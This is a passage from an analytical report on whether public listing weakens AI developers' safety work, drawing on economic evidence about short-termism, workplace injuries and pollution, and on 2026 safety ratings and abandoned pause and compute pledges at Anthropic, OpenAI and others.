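The stock market's support for drilling also didn't last. *Investment Dynamics and Market Power In the U.S. Oil and Gas Industry* (Song, 2025) covers about 356,000 oil and gas wells drilled between 2010 and 2023. Listed and private companies behaved alike until oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015. From 2016, a $1 rise in the oil price led private companies to drill 2.9% more but listed companies only 1.5% more. Lack of money could not explain the gap, because private companies with well-funded private equity owners also responded more than listed ones.

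Shareholders had reason to be unhappy, because a dollar invested in the sector grew to only $1.19 from 2010 to 2019, while a dollar in the S&P 500 index of large American companies grew to $3.01. Song used a language model to classify 15,000 reports by financial analysts and found that they increasingly favoured spending cuts after the collapse. Support for cuts was not necessarily short-termism, because much of the earlier drilling had lost money. Song also suggested that large companies held back to avoid driving up the price of rigs and workers.

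### Which case an AI developer resembles

| Study | Comparison | Result | Main limit for judging AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Completed and withdrawn listings | As many patents, but about 40% less novel | Borderline listings; patents only |
| Asker and colleagues | Similar listed and private companies | Listed companies invest 3.7% of assets, private ones 6.8% | Mostly small companies; no research data |
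| Feldman and colleagues | Listed and private companies' tax returns | Listed companies spend about 50% more on R&D | Companies may list because they plan more research |
| Acharya and Xu | Industries with and without a need for outside money | Listed companies innovate more only where they need the money | Delisting test uses struggling companies |
| Gilje and Taillard | Gas drilling | Private companies respond 60% less to prices | Wells are easy for investors to judge |
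| Song | Oil drilling after 2015 | Private companies respond about twice as much to prices | Large companies may hold back to keep costs down |

An AI developer with huge computing bills looks most like the companies that gained from a listing. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year. That is less than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, and Anthropic also has to pay its staff. Its sales are growing fast, but it still depends on outside money more than most companies do.

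However, Anthropic could already get that money while private. The companies that Acharya and Xu studied had much less private capital available to them. A listing therefore probably adds less to a frontier developer's research than it did to theirs, while pressure from public shareholders could be just as strong.

The extra money may also go mostly to projects other than safety. Investors can see what a new data centre costs and estimate its sales, much as they can with a shale well. Research into whether a model is hiding its intentions is more like the original inventions that became rarer in Bernstein's sample. A listed developer could therefore spend more on research in total while giving a smaller share to safety. Economists who looked only at its research budget, as Feldman and colleagues did, would count this as an increase in long-term investment.

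The oil industry's experience also suggests that evidence from the first months after a listing may not show how companies will behave later. In 2026, investors were willing to pay for AI developers' growth, as oil investors had been in the early 2010s. If AI companies' returns disappoint, shareholders may start to demand cuts. Managers would then have a reason to protect the computing that brings in sales and cut work whose value investors can't see.

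### Earnings forecasts and managers' own shares

A listing changes many things at once, so some economists have looked for the pressures that lead managers to cut spending. One is the pressure to meet earnings forecasts. Analysts at banks and brokers predict what a listed company will earn each quarter, and its share price often drops if it earns less.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed about 400 finance executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Most said they would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing the current quarter's forecast. About 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. The questions were hypothetical, but the executives had little reason to exaggerate how willing they were to harm their own companies.

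Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, found that research spending grew more slowly at companies that just met their earnings forecasts than at companies that just missed them. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so some companies probably met their forecasts by trimming research. Terry also found that managers who just missed their forecasts received lower pay, which gives managers a personal reason to cut research.

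Such cuts could be good for shareholders if the research was wasteful. Asker and colleagues cited evidence against this from Bhojraj and colleagues (2009), who studied companies that narrowly beat their forecasts. These companies cut discretionary spending and avoided an immediate fall in the share price, but they performed worse over a longer period, as one would expect if the cuts were short-termist.

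Delaying a model's release could easily make a developer miss an earnings forecast. Even if every customer buys the model three months later, the sales move into the next quarter. A safety team's salaries are less of a problem, because analysts can include a steady cost in their forecasts. Earnings targets are therefore more likely to discourage an unexpected delay than to shrink a stable research budget.

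Managers' own shares are another source of pressure. Companies often promise managers shares that vest, meaning the managers become free to sell them, on dates set years in advance. According to Asker and colleagues, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2014) found that companies reduced spending on research, equipment and advertising when their managers' shares were about to vest. Because companies set the dates so early, a coincidental shortage of good projects is unlikely to explain the cuts. The finding matches Stein's prediction about managers who expect to sell shares soon. Asker and colleagues also cited Dechow and Sloan (1991), who found that chief executives cut research as they approached retirement.

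Shareholders can also reduce the pressure. According to Asker and colleagues, Bushee (1998) found that companies were less inclined to cut research to improve their earnings when institutions such as pension funds held a large part of the shares. But in their own data, Asker and colleagues found that listed companies responded especially weakly to investment opportunities when many of their institutional owners traded in and out quickly. A developer's safety research may therefore depend less on how much of the company institutions own than on how long they plan to hold their shares.

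If listing seriously harms companies, they should recover when they leave the stock market. Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan (2014) studied American manufacturers that went private and found no gain in productivity. Asker and colleagues acknowledged that this finding conflicts with most of the other evidence they reviewed. The result doesn't rule out short-termism, though, because the buyers of these companies may have had other aims, and productivity is a poor measure of research that takes ten years to produce results.

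### Less frequent reporting

If quarterly targets discourage long-term spending, one remedy would be for companies to report less often. The evidence from past changes in reporting frequency is mixed. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) covers the period from 1950 to 1970, when American companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. Companies invested considerably less after they began to report more often.

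British authorities made quarterly reporting compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. In *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) found that neither change had a significant effect on investment. Most companies kept issuing quarterly reports after the requirement ended.

The British rules required less than the American ones. Companies could describe their quarter in words without publishing full accounts, so the change may have been too small to alter managers' behaviour. But the American evidence comes from a time before computers gave investors constant news about companies, so the British result is probably the better guide for a company whose customers, rivals and investors discuss each new model on the day it appears.

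The SEC's proposal for optional half-yearly reports may soon provide a new test. A listed company would choose each year by ticking a box on its annual report, according to Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026). A company about to list could choose on its S-1, so OpenAI might be able to start with half-yearly reports if the SEC adopts the rule before the company lists.

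Many investors oppose the change. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute had warned of wider information gaps and higher costs. By August, the SEC had received more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed, according to *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) by Keep It Quarterly, which campaigns against the proposal. The group still expected the SEC to go ahead.

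Half-yearly reports would hide some of the short-term cost of a safety delay. If a delay moved $0.3 billion of profit from January–March to April–June, a quarterly report would show a shortfall, but a half-yearly report would not. If the profit moved from June to July, the half-yearly report would still show a shortfall. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* explains that companies could continue to announce quarterly results in earnings releases. If most did, as in Britain, analysts would keep making quarterly forecasts and managers would still have a reason to meet them.

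## Do listed companies spend less on preventing harm?

A company that cuts accident prevention may never notice a difference, because most years pass without a disaster anyway, whereas cutting research eventually leaves it with fewer new products to sell. Much of an AI developer's safety work aims to prevent rare disasters, so evidence on injuries and pollution is more relevant to it than evidence on patents.

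Listed companies that only just meet their earnings forecasts injure more workers and release more toxic chemicals than other listed companies. But studies comparing listed companies with private ones have conflicting results. The results seem to depend on what kind of private owner a company has, how closely outsiders watch it, and whether accidents cost the owner money.

### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

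Earnings targets can lead managers to cut research, and Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel (2017) tested whether such targets also make work more dangerous. They linked injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2011 to the companies that owned the workplaces. They excluded financial companies, where few people get hurt, and regulated companies, which outsiders already supervise. That left 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly workplace records.

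Caskey and Ozel studied companies that met analysts' forecasts exactly or beat them by no more than two cents a share, since some of these had probably squeezed costs or staff to do so. Workplaces at these companies had a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at these companies. Their own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), gives a figure of roughly 12%.

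At companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending per employee was lower and where each employee produced more, which suggests harder work. Caskey and Ozel used this broader measure of spending because companies don't report safety spending separately.

The pattern does not seem to come from a rush of orders that both lifted earnings and exhausted the staff. If it did, companies that beat their forecasts easily should have had the most injuries, and they did not.

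Among the companies that narrowly met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a strong union presence. They were 4.8% lower in states where employers pay more for injury insurance, and lower at companies that relied on government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. Managers seem to protect safety better when they would face consequences for neglecting it.

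The study included only listed companies, so its results show that one stock market pressure is harmful, but not whether private companies are safer overall.

### Workplaces that change owners

If public shareholders make workplaces more dangerous, injuries should fall when a company leaves the stock market. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied listed American companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. These firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. The paper compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the purchase to four years after.

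Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11.1% to 15.0%. The fall began in the second year, which makes sense if new working practices take time to have an effect. Surprise government inspections also found fewer serious violations, so the companies were probably not just reporting fewer of their injuries.

The decline in injuries was largest at companies that many analysts had followed and whose big shareholders had traded in and out quickly. A former private equity executive told the researchers that buyers sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years after a purchase, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Injuries did not fall when private equity firms bought companies that were already private, although that sample was small.

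These findings fit short-termism, but Cohn and colleagues called that conclusion speculative. The new owners made many other changes, such as selling side businesses and monitoring daily operations more closely. Before the purchases, the listed companies' workplaces had been no more dangerous than the comparison workplaces. The safety improvements also seem to have benefited the new owners financially. Companies whose injury rates fell most were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell.

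Coal mines provide evidence about rarer and deadlier accidents. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) followed American mines that came under listed ownership, either because a listed company bought them or because their owner listed. They compared each mine with itself before and after the change, which rules out differences in geology and type of mining. Government inspectors grade each safety violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. Violations graded least likely to cause one rose by 57% after the change, with no clear increase in the other grades.

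Deaths rose by about 0.1 per mine per year, which is 440% of the average rate of 0.022. The exact size of the increase is unreliable because few miners died at the mines that changed status. But violations rose too, and the increase in deaths remained when Gilje and Wittry counted only accidents that killed one person.

The mines also produced 13.2% more coal per hour of work, and violations rose mainly at the mines with the largest productivity gains. Gilje and Wittry estimated that the extra output would be worth about $3.19 million a year to an average mine.

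All of these effects came in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry's explanation, which resembles Stein's model of short-termism, is that shareholders can't tell how much of a bad year is due to prices and how much to poor management, so managers take risks that will probably not end in an accident. However, only 68 of the 1,411 mine owners were listed at any point, and some mines changed status because a listed company took them over, which can disrupt safety whoever the buyer is.

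Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found by contrast that listed companies had fewer injuries than comparable private ones across a wide range of industries. The paper's online appendix gives averages of 7.9 injuries per 100 employees at listed companies and 8.4 at private ones. After adjustments for industry, state, size and finances, the gap was about one injury per 100 employees. The same workplaces also had fewer injuries under listed ownership than under private ownership.

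Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to closer scrutiny of listed companies. Newspapers paid more attention to their safety problems, and when local papers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Regulators also carried out more non-routine inspections of listed companies and fined them more for violations.

Scrutiny may also explain why the coal results differ. The law requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, whoever owns it. A listing therefore adds less scrutiny in coal mining than in most industries, but it still adds pressure from shareholders. Gilje and Wittry also found that when inspectors' offices moved further away, violations rose at listed mines but not at private ones.

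### Pollution

An injured worker may claim compensation or leave, so injuries cost the company something. Greenhouse gases do almost all their damage to people outside the company. Evidence on emissions is therefore more useful for studying the externality, and evidence on injuries for studying short-termism.

*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) combined American emissions records with company accounts from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies emitted 33% less greenhouse gas than comparable listed companies, and 72% less among the largest emitters. Private companies owned by private equity firms emitted about as much as listed ones.

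The result for independent companies may not apply to AI developers. Cooperatives, which belong to their customers and are not run to enrich investors, were the most common type among the private energy companies. Independent private companies made up only about 8% of those with emissions data. Before Shive and Forster adjusted for industry and other differences, listed companies emitted less per dollar of sales.

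*Firm Ownership and Pollution* predicts that companies will pollute less when small shareholders hold more of the votes, because these shareholders have less profit to lose. If that effect exists, it was not strong enough to make the listed companies in Shive and Forster's data cleaner than unlisted ones. Among the listed companies, emissions were higher where the share price reacted strongly to earnings news and lower where mutual funds held more of the shares.

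Earnings targets affect pollution as well as injuries. UCLA Anderson Review described research in which American companies released 15% more toxic chemicals when they just met or beat earnings forecasts. Sulphur dioxide emissions, which the government monitors in real time, showed no increase. The increase in toxic releases was larger at companies with good environmental ratings, perhaps because a good reputation makes an occasional lapse less damaging. An AI developer's reputation for caution may therefore not protect its safety spending in a difficult quarter.

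*Profit vs Planet*, from Smith School of Business, describes a link between earnings pressure and sulphur dioxide pollution in China. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the link appeared at state-owned companies, so government ownership evidently does not remove the pressure.

Analysts can also discourage pollution. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* studied 303 companies that lost analysts when brokerages closed or merged for reasons unrelated to the companies' pollution. Their toxic emissions rose compared with those of similar companies. One possible reason is that analysts notice when managers cut corners to meet forecasts.

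### Nuclear plants and nursing homes

Owners who want more profit don't always reduce safety. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with others before and after the sales and found that safety improved, although some policymakers had feared that the buyers would neglect it. The reactors also generated more electricity.

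*Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* explains that plant managers in a competitive market gain from avoiding safety incidents, because a reactor that shuts down after one has no electricity to sell. However, the study covers the ordinary problems that plants record, not meltdowns, and an owner might work hard to prevent ordinary problems without doing enough to prevent a meltdown. It also tests the effect of market prices rather than of a listing. Entergy, one of the main buyers of the plants, was already listed.

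Private ownership can also make a company less safe, as happened in American nursing homes bought by private equity firms. Atul Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found that private equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay patients by about 11%. Nurse staffing fell, and the homes complied less well with care standards. Because these homes tended to admit healthier patients, a simple comparison of death rates would understate the harm. To estimate the effect, the researchers instead used the distance from each patient's address to nearby homes, which affects where people go but should not affect how ill they are.

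That estimate applies only to patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance. But it shows that private equity firms can run dangerous businesses, even though factories became safer under their ownership. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Profit Over Safety* (2022) describes another case, a company that cleans food-processing plants. After the private equity firm Blackstone bought it in 2018, safety officials investigated three deaths and at least four amputations among its workers. The group campaigns against private equity practices and did not compare the company with similar ones under other owners.

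The factories and the nursing homes may differ because factory owners lose more money when safety is poor. An injury in a factory stops work and raises the owner's insurance bill. Families find it hard to judge the care in a nursing home, so the home can save money on nurses without losing many patients.

### Does financial strain matter more than a listing?

Companies short of money may cut safety whether or not they are listed. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents and other safety incidents, and this pattern was stronger among the smaller airlines. Most of the big airlines were listed throughout, so a listing cannot explain why some were safer than others. Poor management might have caused both the low profits and the accidents.

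Cohn and colleagues similarly found that injuries fell less after buyouts in which the private equity firm put more debt on the company, although they had debt figures for only some of the purchases. If financial strain is the main danger, a listing that raises tens of billions of dollars should make a developer safer, at least until it commits the money to computing contracts.

But a rich company can still press one of its plants to cut costs. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. Cohn and colleagues recounted the official finding that managers, under intense pressure to cut costs, had twice removed a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets. BP as a whole was making large profits at the time. An AI developer with plenty of cash could likewise give its safety team too few chips because another team needed them for a product.

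### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

In its 2020 report on the design and certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure partly blamed financial pressure for the aircraft's two crashes. Airbus was winning orders with its rival A320neo, and Boeing's managers tried to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training for the new model. That gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, as a minor change.

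The committee also identified causes other than money. Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the fault, and it withheld information about MCAS from regulators and airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees. Indonesia's investigators, who examined the first crash, focused on the design, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the actions of the crew and maintenance staff.

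No private company makes large airliners, so we can't compare Boeing with one to see whether its listing reduced its spending on safety. People who blame the stock market point out that Boeing spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. It evidently had enough money for a second sensor and for pilot training. But Boeing also built some of the world's safest airliners during its decades as a listed company, and Airbus is listed too. A private Boeing would have faced the same competitor and the same airlines demanding cheap training.

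The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by avoiding simulator training. Patient shareholders would have wanted the safer design, so the case looks more like short-termism or misjudgement than an externality.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

Researchers can't measure AI safety the way they measure workplace injuries. Caskey and Ozel could detect a 12% difference because about four in every 100 workers were injured each year. Suppose one AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a serious disaster each year and another has a 2% chance. The first has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the second has an 82% chance. If neither caused a disaster in that time, outsiders would learn almost nothing about which developer was twice as dangerous.

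Researchers could study precautions instead of disasters, as Gilje and Wittry did with mine violations. Mine inspectors visit on a legal schedule and record the same things at every mine, whereas AI developers choose many of their own tests and have different models and safeguards. Counting the problems developers report could therefore make the most honest one look the most dangerous.

The coal study is still the closest match in one respect, because mines under listed ownership took more risks that were unlikely to cause an accident, but did not become more careless about everything. An AI developer under similar pressure would probably keep fixing the faults that customers notice and cut back on work to prevent disasters that may never happen. The coal results, like the oil industry's experience, suggest that the cuts would come when revenue is lower than expected.

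The type of harm also matters. Hausman's results suggest that profit-seeking owners will work to prevent AI failures that hurt the developer directly, such as a service outage or a leak of customers' data. But if a criminal used a model to make a weapon, most of the damage would fall on people outside the company, as it does with greenhouse gases. The damage could also exceed everything the company owns, and Shavell argued that liability is a weak deterrent in such cases.

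Regulators supervise AI developers less closely than airlines or nuclear plants. American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) estimated that regulation cost each American nuclear plant between $7.4 million and $15.5 million a year, mostly for paperwork. Reactor owners need a licence to operate, and airliners need certification before they carry passengers. The companies that bought reactors in Hausman's study improved safety under that supervision, and the same profit motive might lead to worse safety without it. Caskey and Ozel's results may apply better to AI, because their study excluded regulated companies.

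Regulators miss a lot even when they supervise companies closely. Chen and Wittry (2026) note in *Production and Externalities* that regulators find many profitable business decisions hard to observe, such as the aggressive marketing of opioids. A developer's decision to shorten a test or release a model early could be just as hard to see.

For AI developers, a listing may also add less of the scrutiny that Liang and colleagues found helpful. Most private companies get little press coverage, but journalists followed Anthropic closely before it listed and follow OpenAI closely now. These developers already had much of the attention that makes listed companies safer, so a listing would mainly add pressure to meet forecasts.

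The private companies that did best in these studies also had owners unlike those of a private AI developer. Some were cooperatives. At the coal mines, listed ownership had an effect only when the mine was near its owner's headquarters, which suggests that private owners took more care when they lived among the miners. OpenAI's outside investors expect a large return, so it is more like the companies owned by private equity firms, which polluted as much as listed ones.

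## What have listed and private AI developers done so far?

Safety records vary far more among individual AI developers than between listed and private developers as groups. In the most detailed recent ratings, private developers took the top two places and the bottom three, with every listed developer in between. Two of the industry's best-known safety promises failed while the companies that made them were private. But SpaceX and Anthropic listed too recently for their conduct to show much about how a listing affects a developer over time.

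### What outsiders can measure

No frontier developer appears to publish an audited figure for its spending on safety, and few disclose how many staff work on it. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, asked nine developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, the name that China's Zhipu uses abroad, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but did not give their sizes.

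Safety staff numbers would be hard to compare even if every developer published them, because developers count different kinds of work as safety. Z.ai described a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards, while Anthropic's list included teams that study how models work inside. A large safety staff could therefore consist mostly of people who build filters for customers.

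The largest sum in the survey answers came from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It has committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI, and in March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion of this within a year. The answer does not show how much will go to each cause. The money also belongs to the foundation, so we cannot infer from it how many chips or engineers the company itself devotes to safety.

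Outsiders can sometimes see how a developer uses its time instead. OpenAI told the institute that outside experts finished safety testing a new model only after staff across the company had started using it. Testing first would have delayed productive use of the model by some weeks, and the institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins. Comparisons like this depend on companies' willingness to answer. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, and for the first time since the index began, xAI did not respond.

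### How the developers score

The Future of Life Institute asked seven independent experts to grade the nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, nine days before SpaceX's shares began trading, so both SpaceX's xAI and Anthropic count as private here. The earlier scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

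| Developer | Ownership on 3 June 2026 | December 2025 | July 2026 | July grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Private | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Listed (Alphabet) | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Listed | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Listed since January 2026 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Listed (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Private (SpaceX) | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
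| DeepSeek | Private | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Private | Not rated | 0.33 | F |

The July scores average 1.28 for the five private developers and 1.27 for the four listed ones. The private developers differ widely. Anthropic earned a B for governance and a B+ for information sharing, while the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The best grade any developer received for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was a D+.

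SaferAI, a French non-profit, found a similar order when it rated safety frameworks in July 2025. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, so the two listed companies again came between the private ones. SaferAI has since updated its ratings. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) described the method, which applies 65 weighted criteria to the frameworks of 12 companies. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework does not mention and 100% for exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

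Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, and IBM, a listed company, came first. IBM is not racing to build the most capable models, so it may have less to lose by being open. The average score fell by 17 points to 41, partly because the Stanford researchers had made several indicators more demanding.

### Problems with the scores

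All these ratings reward disclosure, and a listing forces a company to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones. It can't check what companies say about themselves or judge how much they spend protecting their models from theft. A newly listed developer could therefore score higher by publishing more, without changing its safety work.

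The governance grade partly depends on whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so a developer can score well because of its charter. The overall score is therefore a poor test of whether such charters lead to safer behaviour.

Critics could also object that some indicators reflect the institute's own views. Companies can earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. SaferAI's ratings avoid that problem, but they mainly assess companies' written frameworks. A developer could write an excellent framework and then ignore it when a rival releases a better model.

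eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the institute's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. A newer rating comes closer to measuring that. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks. It first appeared on 1 December 2026, so there are no earlier results from before the listings for comparison. Refusing harmful requests is also something customers can see, so future results could stay steady even if less visible safety work suffered.

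Small changes in the scores mean little. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on military use and on serious incidents, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

Z.ai's listing in Hong Kong shows how easily the scores could mislead. The company listed in January 2026, between the two editions, and its score fell by 0.24. Over the same period, the score fell by 0.11 for Alibaba Cloud, whose parent was already listed, and by 0.55 for DeepSeek, which stayed private. Z.ai seems to have become worse after listing when compared with Alibaba Cloud, but to have done relatively well when compared with DeepSeek. The scores don't show which comparison is right.

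### Promises that failed without a stock market

Anthropic's commitment to pause training was weaker than many people believed. According to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities outran the necessary safeguards. This implied a pause, but Anthropic never promised one outright. Yet one longtime critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as firmly as ropes bound Ulysses to his mast.

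Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026, when it was private. Under the revised *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes reports on its models' risks, with sensitive details removed, and aims to have independent outsiders review them. The public may learn more from these reports than it did under the old policy, but they do not oblige Anthropic to stop. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to restore the commitment.

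The coming listing may have influenced the decision, though no public evidence shows that it did. Anthropic (2026) announced its draft filing on 1 June, and buyers of the shares would probably prefer a company that has not promised to stop work on its next product.

Competition explains the change at least as well, because listed companies retreated too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now made pausing conditional on competitors' actions. Anthropic and OpenAI were private, while Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company had been listed for more than a decade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the developers' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

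Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they supported the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. They would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Such a promise poses little risk to any one company's shareholders, because its rivals would lose sales too.

OpenAI's broken promise is older and easier to judge because it included a number. In July 2023, the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported that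 month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

OpenAI had no public shareholders in 2023 or 2024, so daily share prices and quarterly forecasts cannot explain why it did not keep its promise to give safety research a fifth of the chips it had secured by mid-2023. Its safety researchers were competing for scarce chips with colleagues who had products to launch. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, that amount would be a small part of its computing power today, because the company has added vastly more chips since.

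Safety researchers have also resigned from private developers. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigning within about a week in February 2026. Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic in September over safety concerns. Bernstein found that inventors were more likely to leave companies that listed, but testing whether Anthropic's listing had a similar effect on safety staff would require comparing departures after the listing with the rate before it.

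### Why OpenAI is waiting

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave safety as a reason for not listing in 2026. In a September interview with *Fortune*, he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of recent events in AI safety. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that he also mentioned the work OpenAI had to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could cooperate.

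Altman added that "we don't feel pressure on that", meaning pressure to list soon. In the remarks Estrada reported, Altman did not say that public shareholders would make OpenAI spend less on safety. He may have meant that a listing would distract managers at a dangerous time, or that safety decisions are easier with fewer owners. He may also have meant that investors would pay less for the shares during a public scare about AI, which would be a financial reason to wait.

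OpenAI had other financial reasons to delay its listing. In August, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing fast. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports Friar's view that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility. The company had already signalled that it might wait until 2027 for a higher price. Its losses had widened, Anthropic had just overtaken it in quarterly revenue, and SpaceX's shares had traded unevenly since their debut.

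A 2027 listing was therefore already the likely plan before Altman spoke about safety. Safety concerns can explain at most why he ruled out the earlier date that Friar had left open. Those concerns were probably real, since Coxon's resignation had set off calls to slow AI development in the week of the interview. But a company with cash and worsening losses would have had reason to wait anyway.

### Since the listings

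The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's dropped pause commitment. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

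One of the signers was Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. The ranking is compatible with the complaints because Anthropic's grade was only a C+. The complaints concern what Anthropic did while private, so they are evidence that it entered the stock market with disputed safety practices, but they cannot show that the market caused them.

Amodei had defended Anthropic's approach in September. He argued that refusing to build advanced AI would leave it to authoritarian powers and that building it too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic was trying to show that a careful company could also succeed commercially. At the listing ceremony on 19 November, he went further, saying that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said (NPR,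 *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

The earlier prospectus for investors was more cautious. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible in it, and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if those rivals did too. Amodei's promise at the ceremony did not include that condition. It also did not specify a test that a model must pass, so outsiders would struggle to prove that he had broken it.

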